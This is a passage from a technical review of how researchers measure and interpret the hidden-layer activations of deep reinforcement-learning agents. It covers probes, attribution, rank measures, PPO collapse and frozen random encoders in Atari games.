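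The blue tile never affects the reward, so a network can discard information about it without performing worse. Chung and colleagues chose IMPALA's last convolutional layer because they reasoned that earlier layers might only be processing the image and later ones might contain only what was needed for the current action and value. When they gave the predictor all three convolutional blocks instead of just the last one, it predicted the tile slightly better, probably because the earlier blocks still encoded it.

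Simulation gave better predictions than activations. With an accurate world model, simulation-based predictions for DRC and IMPALA were more accurate than even the plan-based predictions for MuZero and Thinker. Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse by shrinking it, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with "do nothing", or displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Action predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans, while the results for the tile were mixed. But this part of the study used one trained agent per algorithm, and it compared simulation in one pair of agents with plans in another. It gives little support for preferring the activations of an ordinary policy. The practical argument for using activations is that they don't require a world model, which may be hard to learn if the agent's input is, say, a car's camera.

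### Tracing a decision to objects in CoinRun

Besides prediction, a hidden layer can be used to find out which objects influence an agent. Researchers did this for an agent in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and reach a coin. The agent was a feed-forward PPO network that received one 64-by-64 image at a time.

The researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. They scaled one layer's activations from zero to their actual values in ten steps, and measured at each step how sensitive the critic's output was to each activation. An activation's share is its average sensitivity multiplied by its actual value. The shares add up to approximately the difference between the critic's output and its output with the layer set to zero. The researchers then grouped the shares into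 a few directions in activation space, and labelled each direction by looking at the images that activated it most. One direction responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left.

This explained some of the critic's mistakes. For example, its estimate of success once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

A label chosen by eye could still be wrong, so the researchers edited the network. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer receive anything along a given direction, and then ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

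| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Without the left-moving-enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mainly damaged the ability it was meant to damage. (Enemies can turn round, which may account for the 0.97.) The actor and critic share this layer, so directions found through the critic's output also affected the actor's choices. However, the buzzsaw edit did not completely remove the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead of editing the network, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, a higher rate than after the edit. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the attribution missed.

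The result also depended on the layer and the training. The useful layer was the third of five convolutional layers, which were followed by two fully connected layers and then the outputs. A hook on the final layer would therefore record a different z. The researchers found other layers much harder to interpret, and they could make sense of few features in an agent trained on only 100 fixed levels.

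### The case for looking at the inputs

Input attribution continues the same calculation back to the observation to find which pixels or sensor readings influenced the output. The results are in terms people already understand, such as "the ball", so no one has to label directions in a latent space. It usually produces a heat map over a single frame, which is easy to over-interpret.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heat maps with a total for each object. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 inputs and repeatedly added up the relevance of each object's pixels throughout training. They call an object's share of the relevance the agent's "attention" to it, although the networks have no attention mechanism. Because the inputs stayed the same, any change in the shares had to come from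 the weights.

In the Atari game Breakout, DQN and a variant called QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. At some points in training, the two DQN agents lost nearly all their reward after this change, while PPO and A2C played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall affected none of them. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C had similar scores in the normal game, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the difference.

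In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents still gave some attention to that ball, and in a separate test they sometimes pursued it. In a third experiment, a simulated arm had to press the correct one of four buttons. When the buttons were fixed, agents relied heavily on the sense of their own joints and muscles. When the button positions varied during training, agents paid more attention to the sight of the buttons but performed far worse (−4.5 against 76.4).

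The method works best when the relevant things are objects that someone has listed in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that distances and velocities are harder to label. In the reduced CartPole, for instance, attribution could show that lean and swing mattered, but not that the network had combined them into "falling right".

The method also uses the latent layer. Beylier and colleagues first find the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance to the output, then trace each one back to the input. They chose this layer because it was comparable across their algorithms and came immediately before action selection, which is close to Pigozzi and Levin's third criterion.

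### What behaviour alone can prove

A more radical alternative is to ignore the inside of the network and draw conclusions from the agent's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can establish a surprising amount. Their theorem concerns agents that accept a goal as part of the input and can pursue long sequences of subgoals. The environment must have finitely many states, all observable and reachable from one another, and fixed rules. If the agent's probability of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible for every goal of up to n steps, its choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment. The error is at most

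√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.024 when n = 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's step onto a slippery tile succeeds 70% of the time. The robot's goal is to attempt the step ten times, after using its first action to bet on either "at most k successes" or "more than k". A competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is 6 (65% likely) and on "at most k" when k is 7 (62% likely). The point where its choice switches shows that the success rate is about 0.7, without anyone having to inspect an activation.

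Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate goals need no world model. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can work by comparing the temperature with a set point.

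The original theorem covers only agents that choose deterministically and observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and shows that it needs memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet the same way in both cases, and on average falls 44% short of the best achievable success rate. A small average shortfall therefore implies that the agent rarely confuses such histories.

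These theorems apply to few of the policies studied in latent-space research. A PPO agent trained on CartPole, for example, has one fixed task and no input for a goal, so we cannot offer it the bets. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent might also model its environment well but plan badly, in which case a probe could find knowledge that is not evident from its choices.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show which layer to record. The activations determine the policy's choices, so the network as a whole must encode the transition probabilities. But the proof recovers each probability by comparing choices across many goals, whereas a latent vector z comes from a single input. The world model could therefore exist only in the weights, in how the policy's choices change between goals, without appearing in any single z.

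## What can be measured in a latent layer, and what does each measure miss?

Recording z during a rollout gives a table with one row per timestep and one column per unit. The usual measures reduce this table to a count of dimensions, a two-dimensional map, a probe's accuracy, an amount of information or a description of change over time. Most of these results can change while the policy's behaviour stays exactly the same.

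### Active units and dimensions

The simplest measure is the number of active units, but definitions of "active" vary. Norton counts a unit as active if its average activation is above 0.01. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, call a ReLU unit dead if it outputs zero for every observation in a batch, and a tanh unit dead if its standard deviation is below 0.001. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a unit as dormant if its average activation is below 2.5% of the layer's average.

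Counts of active units can reveal that a layer has largely stopped responding to its input. They do not show whether the active units duplicate one another, since 64 copies of one signal count as 64 active units. They can also be a poor guide to which units need repair. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that resetting dormant units failed to restore learning in BRO-net, a newer type of network, and argues for using gradients to choose which units to reset.

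The participation ratio takes duplication into account. If the covariance matrix of the activations has eigenvalues λ, then

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The ratio is n for n equal eigenvalues, and close to 1 if one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The activations vary in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because they vary more in one direction than in the other two.

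Other formulas give different answers for the same data. They use the singular values σ of the activation table. If the activations have a mean of zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, here 2, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Result for eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²) | 2 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of p, where p = σ / (sum of σ) | 2.83 |
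| Feature rank of Moalla and colleagues | fewest directions that account for 99% of the sum of σ² | 3 |

Moalla and colleagues found that different measures of a layer's effective dimensionality often rise and fall together, but their absolute values differ a lot. So a participation ratio of 10 in one paper is not comparable with an effective rank of 10 in another.

Subtracting each unit's mean first can also change the effective rank. Computing the covariance matrix includes this step, but many papers compute the effective rank from the raw activations, where a large mean acts as an extra direction. Two uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 3, have an effective rank of 1.62 on the raw activations and 2 after subtracting the means.

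All three measures count linear dimensions. In Pendulum, the observation contains the cosine and sine of the pole's angle. If the pole turns steadily through full circles, these two numbers have a participation ratio of 2, although a single angle determines both.

Using more dimensions does not necessarily make a policy better. Norton trained three Pong agents with the same settings, and all 64 units in the last hidden layer were active in each. Their participation ratios were 11, 13 and 29. The agent with 29 played worst, winning by an average of 14 points, while the other two won by more than 20. Across nine trained Pong agents, the four with ratios up to 12.6 played at expert level and the five with ratios of 17.7 or more did not. Norton warns that a single agent with a ratio between 12.6 and 17.7 could break this pattern.

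The ratio also depends on the test conditions. One of Norton's trained Breakout agents had a ratio of 8.9 in the ordinary game and 3.6 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Estimates from 30 test episodes could be off by as much as 5.

### Variation that the policy head ignores

In SB3's default CartPole network, the policy head computes two scores from the 64 numbers in z, and softmax depends only on the difference between them. Scores of 0.2 and 0.6 give the same probabilities as scores of 10.2 and 10.6. The policy can therefore be written as

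P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d · z + c)))

where d is the head's weights for "right" minus its weights for "left", and c is the difference between the two constants. Only the position of z along the direction d affects the action. Moving z in any of the 63 directions perpendicular to d changes nothing.

Suppose z has a variance of 1 along d, 100 along one perpendicular direction, and no variance in any other direction. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on the action. The participation ratio is 101² / (100² + 1²) = 1.02. If further training reduced the perpendicular variance from 100 to 1, the ratio would rise to 2. A researcher might then report that the representation had become richer, although the mapping from d · z to the action had not changed.

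The same reasoning applies to larger heads. In Pong, which has six actions, the action probabilities depend on at most 5 of the 512 directions in z. The other directions may still be useful. In a coupled agent, for instance, the critic's head may use one of them.

Measuring how strongly the action responds to the observation excludes variation in z that never reaches the action. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated walking robots using the policy Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each observed number changes each action. It averages this table over a group of states and calculates the effective rank of the result, which cannot exceed the number of action dimensions (12 for the four-legged robot Spot). However, opposite responses in different states can cancel out in the average.

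Averaging a latent layer's rank over whole episodes can hide how the rank varies between states. Tommaselli and colleagues compared 15 plain networks with 15 SimBa networks, which use normalisation and connections that skip layers. Averaged over all states, the ranks were almost identical, at 9.85 and 9.77. But in the SimBa policies, the rank was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when three or four were. In the plain policies, it was 0.11 higher.

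The difference also depended on the units of the observations. Tommaselli and colleagues had scaled each observed number by its typical variation. In raw units, the figures were 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant.

### Rescaling a unit without changing the policy

Tripling a ReLU unit's input triples its output. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, the next layer receives the same input, so the policy is unchanged for every observation.

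The rescaling does change the measures of z. Two uncorrelated units with a variance of 1 each have a participation ratio of 2. After the rescaling, their variances are 9 and 1, and the ratio is 10² / (81 + 1) = 1.22. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.75. A unit with an average activation of 0.008 would rise to 0.024 and count as active under Norton's threshold.

Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before the calculation removes this problem, but gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. It also does not remove variation that the head ignores. A tanh unit cannot be rescaled in this way because its output does not grow in proportion to its input. The problem therefore affects SB3's default SAC and DQN networks, but not its default PPO network for vector observations.

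### Two-dimensional maps

Plotting z along its first two principal components preserves distances in those two directions and discards the other directions. t-SNE and PaCMAP are non-linear alternatives designed to keep neighbouring points together. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points on the map until their probabilities are similar to the original ones.

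Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, used PaCMAP, which works with three kinds of pairs: near neighbours, pairs at a middling distance, and pairs that are not neighbours. If D is the squared distance between two points on the map, the pair adds one of these terms to the loss:

- near neighbours: D / (10 + D)
- middling pairs: D / (10,000 + D)
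- non-neighbours: 1 / (1 + D)

The algorithm changes the weights of the three terms as it runs. The loss for a pair of neighbours rises from 0.09 at D = 1 to 0.91 at D = 100, which pulls them together, while the loss for a pair of non-neighbours falls from 0.50 to 0.01 over the same range, which pushes them apart.

Such a map is a quick way to find moments worth examining. Remman and colleagues used one to find two landings in Lunar Lander, one failed and one successful, that began close together in latent space. But they point out that the positions are arbitrary and the axes have no units. Once two non-neighbours are well apart, moving them further apart hardly affects the loss, so a wide gap on the map is weak evidence of a large distance in latent space. Maps made separately for two checkpoints cannot be compared point by point.

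Both methods also start from distances in the full latent space, so a rescaled unit or a direction that the policy ignores can create clusters unrelated to what the policy does. Any grouping seen on a map needs to be checked in the original 64 or more dimensions, and then against the actions.

### Probes and the ball in Pong

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts a label, but not that the policy head uses that sum. In CartPole, a probe could predict the cart's position perfectly from a direction perpendicular to d. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

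Most probes need labels, so researchers find only what they thought to look for. In a status update on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe an attempt to find value without labels in PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They adapted contrast-consistent search, a method developed for language models. At each timestep, they recorded the network's activations from both players' points of view. Pong is zero-sum, so a position worth v to one player should be worth −v to the other. They therefore trained a probe to make its outputs for the two points of view sum to zero, and added a second loss term to keep it from always outputting zero.

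In the last layer of the critic, the probe found something resembling value. In the actor and some other layers, it found which side the ball was on or approaching. Both of these also reverse when the players swap places, so they meet the training condition as well as value does. Probes trained on the critic's outputs did recover value from the actor.

This was an early exploration, and Dumas and colleagues did not score the probes numerically. The critic's value estimates were about even for most positions until the ball had passed the paddle, so there was little variation in value to detect. The study is therefore poor evidence about what the actor represents, but it does show that a probe can satisfy its training condition by detecting a different quantity from the one the researchers intended.

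### Estimates of mutual information

Mutual information is hard to estimate from continuous activations. Garcin and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method. For each of N samples, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour when X and Y are taken together. It then counts how many other samples lie within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. If these counts are n(X) and n(Y), the estimate is

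I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n(X) + 1) + ψ(n(Y) + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are unrelated, many samples are close in one variable but not in the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero. If X and Y are closely related, the counts are low and the estimate is high. The result is in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

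The number of samples limits how much mutual information the method can detect. If Y is an exact copy of a continuous X, the true mutual information is infinite, but with 1,000 samples and k = 3, both counts are 2 and the estimate is 6.0 nats. With 64 units, even the nearest neighbours can be far apart, and the estimate tends to be too low. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the true value, but it changes which samples are neighbours, so it can change the estimate.

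Garcin and colleagues estimated four quantities, where Z is the latent and Z′ is the latent one step later:

- I(Z;L) measures how well the latent identifies the training level, L.
- I(Z;V) measures how much it reveals about the return from that point on, V.
- I(Z;Z′) measures how well consecutive latents can be matched to each other.
- I((Z,Z′);A) measures how well two consecutive latents identify the action A taken between them.

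A theorem uses I(Z;L), the mutual information between the actor's latent Z and the training level L, to limit the expected drop in return from the training levels to the full range of levels. If the value of every state lies between −D/2 and D/2, the expected drop is at most √(2D² × I(Z;L) / number of training levels). With 200 training levels and I(Z;L) = 1 nat, that limit is a tenth of D. Because this is only an upper limit, a high I(Z;L) makes overfitting possible but doesn't show that it has happened.

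### Measures over time

The simplest measure over time is lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation ρ between an activation and its own value one step later. For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, any correlation can be converted to mutual information:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 0.83 nats of mutual information, and one of 0.99 to 1.96 nats. Pigozzi and Levin used this approach to measure information between pairs of units one step apart. Their paper prints the formula without the logarithm. That version would give −0.5 for unrelated variables, but mutual information cannot be negative.

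The formula fails when the relationship between two activations is not linear. If one activation is the square of another that is distributed symmetrically around zero, the correlation and the estimate are both zero, even though the second activation completely determines the first. Pigozzi and Levin brought the data closer to a normal distribution by replacing each value with its rank and mapping the ranks onto a normal curve, but 28.53% of the units still failed a test of normality. One possible reason is that some ReLU units often output exactly zero, and ranking cannot spread out identical values. The transformation also treats each unit separately, so it does not guarantee that pairs of units follow a joint normal distribution.

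Measures over time, such as autocorrelation, depend on how quickly the environment changes as well as on what the network computes. A heavy pendulum's angle changes only slightly between timesteps, so most units that respond to the angle have a high autocorrelation, even in an untrained network.

High predictability is also not always desirable. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest latent that allows perfect decisions has two values, one for each action. One part's condition does not predict the next part's, so I(Z;Z′) is zero even though the actor is perfect.

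More elaborate measures of how the latent changes over time include Φr, which compares what the whole latent predicts about its future with what its parts predict, and Lyapunov indicators, which measure how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate.

### Does a fall in feature rank make PPO fail?

These measures are best known for their use in explaining why some agents stop learning or get worse. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on Atari games and on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, with separate networks for actor and critic. The actor's feature rank eventually declined in five of six games and in seven of eight robot set-ups. Performance also collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. Making more passes over each batch of experience sped up both declines.

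At the end of such a collapse, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer is dead. The head then receives only zeros, so its bias terms alone determine the output, and the policy gives the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state.

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent such drastic changes, and Moalla and colleagues explain why it can fail. Suppose that only one unit is still alive, with an activation of 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and that an action with a probability of 50% in both states turns out better than expected in both. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, updates from a state stop once the action's probability there reaches 60%. But both states depend on the same weights, and any change to them moves the log-odds in y twice as far as in x. When the probability in y reaches 60%, it is only 55% in x, so the updates from x continue. By the time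 it reaches 60% in x, it is 69% in y, or 1.38 times its old value. In a richer representation, different states share fewer active directions, so an update for one has less effect on the others.

Moalla and colleagues also tested a penalty on changes in the weighted sums that enter the last hidden layer's activation function. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty kept the rank higher, left fewer dead units and prevented the collapse. But it restrains the network in several ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of rank. In the same two games, letting the actor and critic share their hidden layers reduced the highest ranks and still helped to prevent collapse. Violations of the clipping limit were linked to rank only near collapse, at single-digit ranks in Atari.

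*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes the latent towards equal variance in all directions. It reports higher rank, fewer dormant units and better performance in experiments with PPO and a relative of DQN. The reason, according to the paper's theory, may be that when a linear output layer learns by gradient descent, its error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance there. An error along a direction with a variance of 0.04 therefore takes 100 times as long to correct as one along a direction with a variance of 4, which makes it harder for the layer to keep up with changing targets.

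Tommaselli and colleagues, by contrast, found that feature rank can rise when training becomes more aggressive. They doubled the number of passes over each batch, as Moalla and colleagues had done, and feature rank increased in every configuration, by roughly 25% for SimBa, while the reward for a good gait did not improve. Rank also gave inconsistent comparisons between network types. On Spot's standard flat task, the SimBa networks had effective ranks of 61 to 75 and the plain networks 35 to 49. In the version used to prepare policies for the real robot, the order reversed, with 11 to 13 for SimBa and 19 to 23 for the plain networks, although the rewards were similar. (This last comparison used one run per network size.)

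Some agents keep learning after a collapse. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies the critics of SAC agents that made up to 16 updates per timestep. On the running task HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but the return kept rising. Periodically resetting the critic raised the return further, so the dormant units may still have hurt performance. On two other tasks, the share of dormant units early in training predicted which runs would later diverge no better than chance, whereas early growth in the size of the Q-values was a good predictor. These results come from unusually wide SAC critics and may not carry over to PPO actors.

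The cause of a failure can also be outside the latent layer. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with continuous actions, which are sampled from a bell curve whose width σ is often a trainable number separate from the latent layer. As σ shrinks, the agent explores less. Under the paper's assumptions, the gradients also grow at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ².

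Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot walking on a floor that becomes more or less slippery every 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO collapses on this task, but a penalty on large weights prevents the collapse. They recorded how σ changed in the runs with the penalty and imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO, which then performed about as well as PPO with the penalty. A researcher who recorded only z would have missed the variable that made the difference. However, σ cannot explain the Atari collapses, because policies with discrete actions have no σ. Grieco and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what causes such failures, and that many of the proposed causes have known counterexamples.

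### Controls for a latent-space analysis

An untrained copy of the network, given the same stored observations as the trained one, shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the inputs. Without this comparison, a fall in rank during training is easy to misread as damage. In most of the runs that Bu and colleagues used to compare tasks and update rates, the critic's effective rank was highest before training.

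Shuffling the timesteps tests whether a result depends on their order. I(Z;Z′) should fall to zero, and whatever remains is estimation error. Correlations between a latent and another slowly changing quantity need a different test, because two unrelated series that both drift can appear correlated. Suppose both have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95 that decays exponentially at longer lags. Then 500 timesteps are equivalent to only about 26 independent ones, and the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 0.09 to 0.39. Shuffling individual timesteps would destroy the drift and hide this problem. It is better to shift one series by a random number of steps, or to pair latents from one episode with labels from another.

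A baseline on the observations shows what information was available without the network. In Pong, the image shows which side the ball is on, so finding this information in z does not show that the agent worked it out. For a recurrent policy, the baseline should also include past observations and actions.

Testing whether a result holds beyond a single training run requires several seeds. Bu and colleagues ran SAC 64 times on the Walker2d task, changing only the seed, and 31 runs diverged. At that rate, three runs would all have the same outcome about a quarter of the time. The sample size for a claim about training is the number of trained networks, regardless of how many timesteps are recorded from each.

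An intervention tests whether the policy uses what was measured. When Norton set all the active units of a hidden layer to zero, the Pong agents fell to the level of random play. For the trained agents with all 64 units active, this removed the entire layer, so the collapse was inevitable. A more informative test removes one direction and compares the effect with that of removing a random direction of equal variance. With a linear head, the researcher can calculate the effect in advance. In CartPole, moving z by one unit along d changes the log-odds of pushing right by the length of d, and moving it perpendicular to d doesn't change them.

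## What do the feature extractor, the actor and the critic each learn?

Researchers can study what one part of a network learns by changing only how they train that part. They have trained the feature extractor in advance or left it untrained, and they have compared agents whose actor and critic share an extractor with agents in which each has its own.

### A latent learned before the policy

In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated Kuka robot arm to lift an object out of a tray. The arm received a small negative reward that rose towards zero as the gripper approached the object, and a large positive reward for a successful lift.

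One set of agents learned directly from camera images. The other set received a short code for each image from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. McInroe and colleagues trained the VAE beforehand on 10,000 images collected while an arm moved at random, so the reward did not influence the code. In both sets, the actor and critic shared a base network whose 64 outputs served as z.

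The agents with the code learned much faster. When the object was always in the same place, they succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, while the image agents succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object's position varied, the agents with the code reached nearly 40% and the image agents learned nothing useful. Each result is an average of three runs.

McInroe and colleagues then recorded z during successful episodes, plotted it along its first three principal components and coloured each point by its reward. In the trained agents, points with similar rewards were close together. In an image agent, this grouping appeared between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, around when the success rate began to rise. The agents with the code showed the grouping before training, when their policy networks still had random weights. McInroe and colleagues concluded that a policy must organise its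 latent before it can learn to choose good actions.

The maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. McInroe and colleagues judged the order by eye, and in the image agent it appeared at about the same time as the improvement, so either could have led to the other. The order may also have little to do with the task. A gripper approaches an object gradually, so successive images look alike and have similar rewards, and any encoding that keeps similar images together will arrange them by reward.

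In one image agent, every point on the map collapsed to a single location by episode 5,000 and stayed there. Such a network gives the same action probabilities for every image. McInroe and colleagues attributed the collapse to a poor initial representation, but did not test this by changing the representation while keeping the same network.

Extractors that learn during ordinary training also seem to settle early. In *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (2021), maps of where the extractor responded to the image changed a lot in the first 20% of training and little afterwards, while later layers of the policy kept changing. The method in that paper saves computation by freezing the extractor partway through training, but according to the paper, freezing it at its random starting weights is ineffective.

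### A feature extractor that never learns

Norton's Atari agents with frozen random convolutional layers did better than that warning suggests, although many of the 64 units in FC1, the first trained layer, were inactive. For Pong without "sticky actions" (a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action), the summary table lists 1 to 3 active units for the frozen agents, compared with 58 to 64 for agents with trained extractors. The frozen agents had 19 to 26 active units in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders.

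The figure of 1 to 3 does not match the individual runs in the appendix. Five frozen agents that learned Pong without sticky actions had 3, 4, 6, 8 and 8 active units. All five played well, with final scores between +16 and +20 on a scale from −21 to +21. The agents with only one or two active units learned in a different software framework, with sticky actions, and lost more points than they won. The correct range for frozen agents that play Pong well without sticky actions is 3 to 8.

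Norton originally interpreted the number of active units as a measure of each game's complexity. Pong has about five variables that matter, such as the position and speed of the ball, whereas Space Invaders has dozens. A few months later, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) withdrew this interpretation and offered a different explanation.

A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is negative for every screen gets no training signal and stays at zero. Whether this happens depends largely on what Norton calls the offset of the layer's inputs:

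offset = length of the average input vector / √(sum of the inputs' variances)

For two inputs with means of 3 and 4 and variances of 0.16 and 0.09, the offset is 5 / 0.5 = 10. Each unit has a boundary in input space and is on for the screens on one side of it. When the offset is high, the screens form a tight cluster far from zero, and a randomly placed boundary usually misses the cluster. The unit is then either on for every screen or off for all of them.

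Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes. The median offset after a random extractor is therefore 27.5 in Pong, compared with 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. Ranking the games by this offset predicts their numbers of active units just as well as ranking them by complexity.

To separate the two explanations, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, which lowers the offset without changing the game. The table shows the ranges for six random sets of starting weights, each used in all four settings for 50 million steps. A unit counts as active if it was on for at least 1% of screens.

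| Extractor | Screens | Pong: active units | Pong: steps to reach +18 | Breakout: active units | Breakout: average training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Unaltered | 3–6 | not reached | 9–26 | 15–27 |
| Frozen | Average subtracted | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 million | 30–37 | 21–24 |
| Trained | Unaltered | 63–64 | 2.8–4.6 million | 43–55 | 219–241 |
| Trained | Average subtracted | 64 | 1.7–2.3 million | 42–53 | 226–254 |

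On Pong, the same random feature extractors gave either 3 to 6 active units or 59 to 63, so the number of active units cannot measure how complex the game is.

Much of what the trained extractor learned in Pong may have been to put existing information in a form that the next layer could use. In the table, a frozen extractor with the average screen subtracted did about as well as a trained one on unaltered screens. The random features already contained the necessary information, since weighted sums of them predicted the positions of the ball and paddles with an R² of at least 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the extractor could learn, it reduced the offset by itself, from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4.

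In Breakout, the trained extractor added about 200 points to the score, and subtracting the average screen did not eliminate this difference. Norton does not know why. The frozen extractors still had an offset of 2.9 to 4.2 after the subtraction, but Norton did not test whether removing this remaining offset would help.

More active units do not by themselves make an agent better. Norton reduced the learning rate of FC1 in frozen Pong agents to 1/49 of its usual value, which raised the number of active units to between 34 and 41. None of these agents reached a score of 0. The lower learning rate may have held them back, so the test doesn't show that the extra units were useless.

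Most of these comparisons use one run for each set of starting weights. Subtracting the average screen also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the offset may not account for the whole effect.

### What the active units do in Pong and Breakout

Norton's first paper also followed three frozen Pong agents through training, with 47 checkpoints in all. The number of active units settled early, and the score improved much later:

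| Active units after settling | Steps until the count settled | Steps until the score passed 0 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15 million | 50 million | +18.7 |
| 7 | 30 million | 95 million | +18.5 |
| 5 | 30 million | 135 million | +14.1 |

Norton concluded that the network first settles on a small set of units and then learns to use them. This order is clear in all three agents, but the mechanism may be simple. With a frozen extractor, the inputs to FC1 never adapt, so a unit that has gone silent on every screen has little chance of recovering. In the later study's trained Pong agents, the number of active units fell to between 16 and 23 within the first half million steps and then recovered to 63 or 64.

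The agents with fewer units also took longer to learn, but three agents are too few to establish a trend. These three were a selected group, since only about 3 in 20 frozen agents passed an early screening test under this training scheme.

Learning continued after the set of active units had stopped changing. In the agent with seven active units, the participation ratio after the next layer, FC2, rose from 6.6 to 11.7 while the score rose from −13 to +18.

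Norton's main evidence that the active units matter is the removal test described earlier, in which every Pong agent dropped to −21, the worst possible score. This drop is not evidence of a bottleneck in the trained agents, because the test removed their whole layer. The test is only slightly more informative for the frozen agents. Their remaining units have average activations close to zero by definition, so FC2 receives almost the same input whatever is on the screen. At the first checkpoint, two of the three agents already scored −21, so removing units could not have made them worse.

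When Norton silenced the inactive units of one frozen agent and kept its three active ones, the agent's score fell only from +15.2 to +14.8, so the inactive units contributed little.

Freeway, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, shows why such tests are necessary. Pressing "up" in every frame earns about 65% of the best score. Some frozen agents had a few active units but scored the same without them, and one had no active units and went up only because of constants in its network.

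In Breakout, Norton compared the number of active units in FC1 with the participation ratio of the activations after FC2. In tests with sticky actions, six frozen agents had 17 to 25 active units. Their participation ratios averaged about 10 in one group of three and 14 in the other. A trained agent had 51 active units but a ratio of 3.6. Norton interprets this to mean that frozen agents rely on a few fairly independent units, while trained agents spread the same signals over many redundant ones.

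However, the two measures come from different layers, so a low ratio after FC2 does not prove that the 51 units in FC1 are redundant. The contrast also nearly disappears without sticky actions, where the trained agent's ratio was 8.9 and the frozen agents that Norton tested averaged 9.5. The agents also differed in skill. With sticky actions, the trained agent scored 298 and the best frozen agent scored 130.

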